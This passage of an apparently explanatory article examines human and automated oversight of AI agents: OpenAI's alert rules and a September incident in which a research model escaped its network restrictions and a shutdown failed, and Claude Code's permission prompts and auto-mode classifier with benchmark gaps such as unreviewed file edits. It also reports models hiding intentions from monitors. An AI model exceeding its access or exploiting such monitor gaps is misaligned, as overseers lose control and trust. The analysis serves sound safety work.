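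If there were 20 million sessions, the system raised a moderate alert in about one of every 20,000. At half an hour each, reviewing 1,000 alerts would take 500 hours, or about three months' work for one person. If the monitor had flagged 1 per cent of sessions instead, reviewing the 200,000 alerts would have taken 100,000 hours, or about a year's work for 50 people.

The 1,000 alerts were moderate, so the August rule would not have required a pause for any of them. But if a monitor sent 1,000 top-priority alerts, nearly all of them false, and staff needed more than half an hour to clear a fifth of them, they would have to pause work about 200 times. A strict rule can then make alarm fatigue worse, because researchers would lose time and on-call staff would be under pressure to declare an alert false on weak evidence.

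The number of alerts also does not show how many real problems the monitor missed. A lack of alerts is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model may know it is being watched because, as AFP reported, OpenAI's 2025 research found that such a model can learn to conceal its intentions in its reasoning.

Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run. The company initially required monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in training or tests, and for all tool use by Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities.

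### The alert of 20 September

A month after OpenAI announced the rule, an internal research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

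The monitor worked, and a person saw the alert promptly. If the 30-minute rule applied, though, staff should have stopped the run about two hours earlier. Anyone who relies on an automatic shutdown also has to check that the activity has stopped, because a shutdown command can be sent without taking effect. The valve lamp at Three Mile Island likewise showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent.

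OpenAI was more cautious about restarting than it had been in July, when it repaired the package service and let the same model try again. This time it paused all training, tests and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tried again to break through the restrictions. According to the Indian news agency IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI explained that its safety case, the structured argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, and planned a new run with further work on its behaviour.

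In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on its most advanced models. This would extend the principle behind the 30-minute rule, because staff would have to justify continuing even when no alert had sounded. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This should help when a shutdown fails, as one did in September, but nobody gave such an order in June.

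## Claude Code, 2026: people and a classifier judging an AI agent's commands

At OpenAI, staff had to judge one alert about a whole test. Programmers who use a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software on their computers, make smaller decisions of this kind all day. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user for permission before most commands, which could range from running some tests to deleting a database.

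Anthropic reports that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests in March 2026 (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and 97 per cent by August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

A permission request gives little warning of danger because it appears before harmless and dangerous commands alike. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so users can spot a dangerous command only by reading it, and alarm fatigue makes them less likely to do so with every request. By June, half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

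In March Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode. A second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks the agent's commands in the user's place. In August the company made this the default mode for individual and team plans. It now applies to interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

### One dangerous command in each session

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode.

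| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped only slightly, from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

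Early in a session, testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests they stopped about 5 per cent, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. In ordinary work, where most requests are probably harmless, users reject 3 per cent of them. The two groups are different people, but late in a session the testers seem to have been only slightly more likely to stop a dangerous command than users are to reject any given command.

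The difference between people and the classifier is far too large to be chance, but it may be smaller in real work. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose work was at risk. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline over a session compares different people. Anthropic also did not report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

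Data from real use suggest the same. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work, and an AI model graded the harm.

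None of this shows that the classifier is better than a careful expert. In March, Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project, describes the changes it proposes and waits for approval. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action.

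A plan is easier to judge than a command because users can compare it with what they asked for. To judge a command, they need to know what it will do and how it fits into a series of steps they may not have followed. Deleting a folder may be sensible if the next step rebuilds it, but the user can't see that from the command alone. A plan also usually arrives before the changes begin, when the user is still thinking about the task, whereas commands keep interrupting other work. Rejecting a plan is easy, since the user can say what to change and the agent will revise it.

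The 39 per cent does not measure how well people detect danger, because many of those users probably just wanted a different approach, and Anthropic did not insert dangerous plans to see how many people would notice.

People may also accept an agent's framing without realising it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis. The analysts had to choose between defensible options, such as measuring a farm's harvest per hectare or per dollar spent, and the researchers randomly selected which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time expected if the agent had no influence. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reports that about half of those surveyed later said the final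 recommendation was more their own idea than the AI's. The analysts were not wrong to agree, but a user who reads an agent's plan may likewise fail to consider the alternatives it leaves out.

Even a good review of a plan cannot replace checking the commands. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which the user asked the agent to run a database migration, a routine update to how a database is organised. The project's migration command also deleted three tables. A plan that said "run the migration" would have matched the request without mentioning the deleted tables.

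### When five blocks in six are false

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and anything it flags goes through a second review in which the model reasons step by step. Anthropic published the error rates for both stages in March.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

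Anthropic measured the rate of false blocks on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work. It measured the miss rate on only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The company has also changed the classifier since March.

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Then 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the classifier blocks about 8 of them. It also blocks 0.4 per cent of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. A block is strong evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 0.83 / 0.004, or about 200. But dangerous actions are so rare that about five blocks in six are still false.

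A user who overrides every block will therefore be right five times in six but lose all the protection the blocks provide. The table compares this with checking each block, assuming that the check catches nine dangerous actions in ten and wrongly rejects one harmless action in twenty.

| Response to the 48 blocks | Harmless actions allowed | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Override them all | 40 | 8 |
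| Accept them all | 0 | 0 |
| Check each one | 38 | 1 |

At a minute each, the checks would take 48 minutes, while reading all 10,000 actions for ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours. The August study does not show how good such checks would be, because the testers saw only ordinary permission requests. People might read more carefully if they knew the classifier had already blocked a command.

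The share of blocks that are false depends on how common dangerous actions are assumed to be. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, the classifier would block about 40 harmless actions for every 83 dangerous ones, and a user who overrode every block would be wrong two times in three.

The same arithmetic shows why Anthropic accepted more misses in the second stage. In 10,000 actions, the fast filter alone would catch one more dangerous action but produce about 850 false blocks instead of 40. With that many interruptions, more users might have switched the checks off.

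### A test with ambiguous requests

An independent test in April had much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests called AmPermBench. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computing system where other jobs have similar names. For each request, the researchers had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to change.

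The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something it should have left alone. Auto mode let through 115 of those, or 81 per cent.

Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits that never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder without review, because users can normally inspect and reverse such edits later. When the usual tool for a task was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or other items, which had the same effect. Ji and colleagues do not think the agent was trying to avoid the classifier; it used whatever tool was available. The lack of a block was no evidence that these edits were safe, because nothing had checked them.

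The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed. It blocked 27 of 91 unauthorised actions (30%) and 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%), so the likelihood ratio of a block was slightly below 1. On these tasks, a block was no evidence that the agent had gone too far.

Ji and colleagues say that their figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because the two tests used very different tasks. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Their benchmark put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier often needed information about who owned a job or which system it belonged to in order to tell them apart, but it does not receive the results of the agent's commands. The commands in the August study were clearly dangerous, so the classifier could recognise most of them without that information.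 At launch, Anthropic had warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

The benchmark also covers only four kinds of invented task, with one model and one attempt at each request. An AI model classified each action as authorised or not, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases. The results are a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday use, but they show which dangers it is likely to miss.

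### What to check after a block

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, the agent might try a force-push, which overwrites the version of the work stored on a shared server, when the user had only asked it to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a project).

Users can best settle this question because they know what they meant. Before overriding a block, they should read the exact command, find out who owns what it would change, and consider whether they intended the change. They should also check whether the change can be undone, and make a backup if it can't.

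Claude Code keeps a list of blocked actions, and users can look up the rule each one matched. According to Anthropic's documentation, the right response depends on the cause. If the agent needs to reach a particular service throughout the task, the user can add it to a list of trusted destinations. If the command is routine, the user can write a rule that allows it. If the action is a one-off, the user can state their intention and let the agent try again. The first two remedies also apply to future actions, so they require more confidence than the third.

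Reading a command may not be enough to judge it, because its effects can depend on a script or program it runs. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. They then tested an AI approver, varying the information it received.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
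|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a report of the command's effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers produced the report by running each command in an isolated copy of the project and recording what changed. In the database case, the file shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so even an approver who did not understand the program had good reason to suspect that the command had deleted data.

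When auto mode was tested on the same tasks, 62.7 per cent of the dangerous ones ended in harm, although the researchers used a different classifier model from Anthropic's default. A trial run cannot undo anything the command sends to another computer, and a malicious program could run harmlessly during the trial and do its damage later.

### How auto mode handles overrides

Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent that has misunderstood a request will base its explanation on the same misunderstanding, so the explanation is not independent evidence. The classifier did worse on the real cases of overreach when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Users also should not override a block just because the agent gives a good reason for its command.

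After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A false block therefore usually means one more attempt, so the classifier can block actions that are probably harmless without much disruption. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

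If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. That is plausible, but an agent that keeps attempting something forbidden would produce the same pattern, so the user has to look at what the agent was trying to do. Approving the action restarts auto mode, so a careless approval also ends the pause.

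Automated runs often have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. The current version refuses the blocked action but lets the agent keep working, whereas OpenAI's 30-minute rule would pause the activity until somebody had cleared the alert. Letting the agent continue avoids losing a long run to false blocks, but it gives a misbehaving agent more chances to find an action that the classifier misses.

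Users can override most blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. Telling the agent "you can force-push" is not enough, because the user must also name the branch, the line of work it would overwrite. The permission covers one action unless the user says it should last. This makes it much narrower than the approval at Chernobyl, which stayed in force after the test had changed.

Users cannot override some blocks by giving permission in the conversation, including those on sending code or passwords to an outside destination. They have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This extra step should prevent some careless overrides, but leaving auto mode can also weaken other protections. Auto mode suspends any broad rules the user has written to let commands run without review, and those rules take effect again when the user leaves it. Someone who leaves auto mode to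 run one command should therefore turn it back on straight afterwards.
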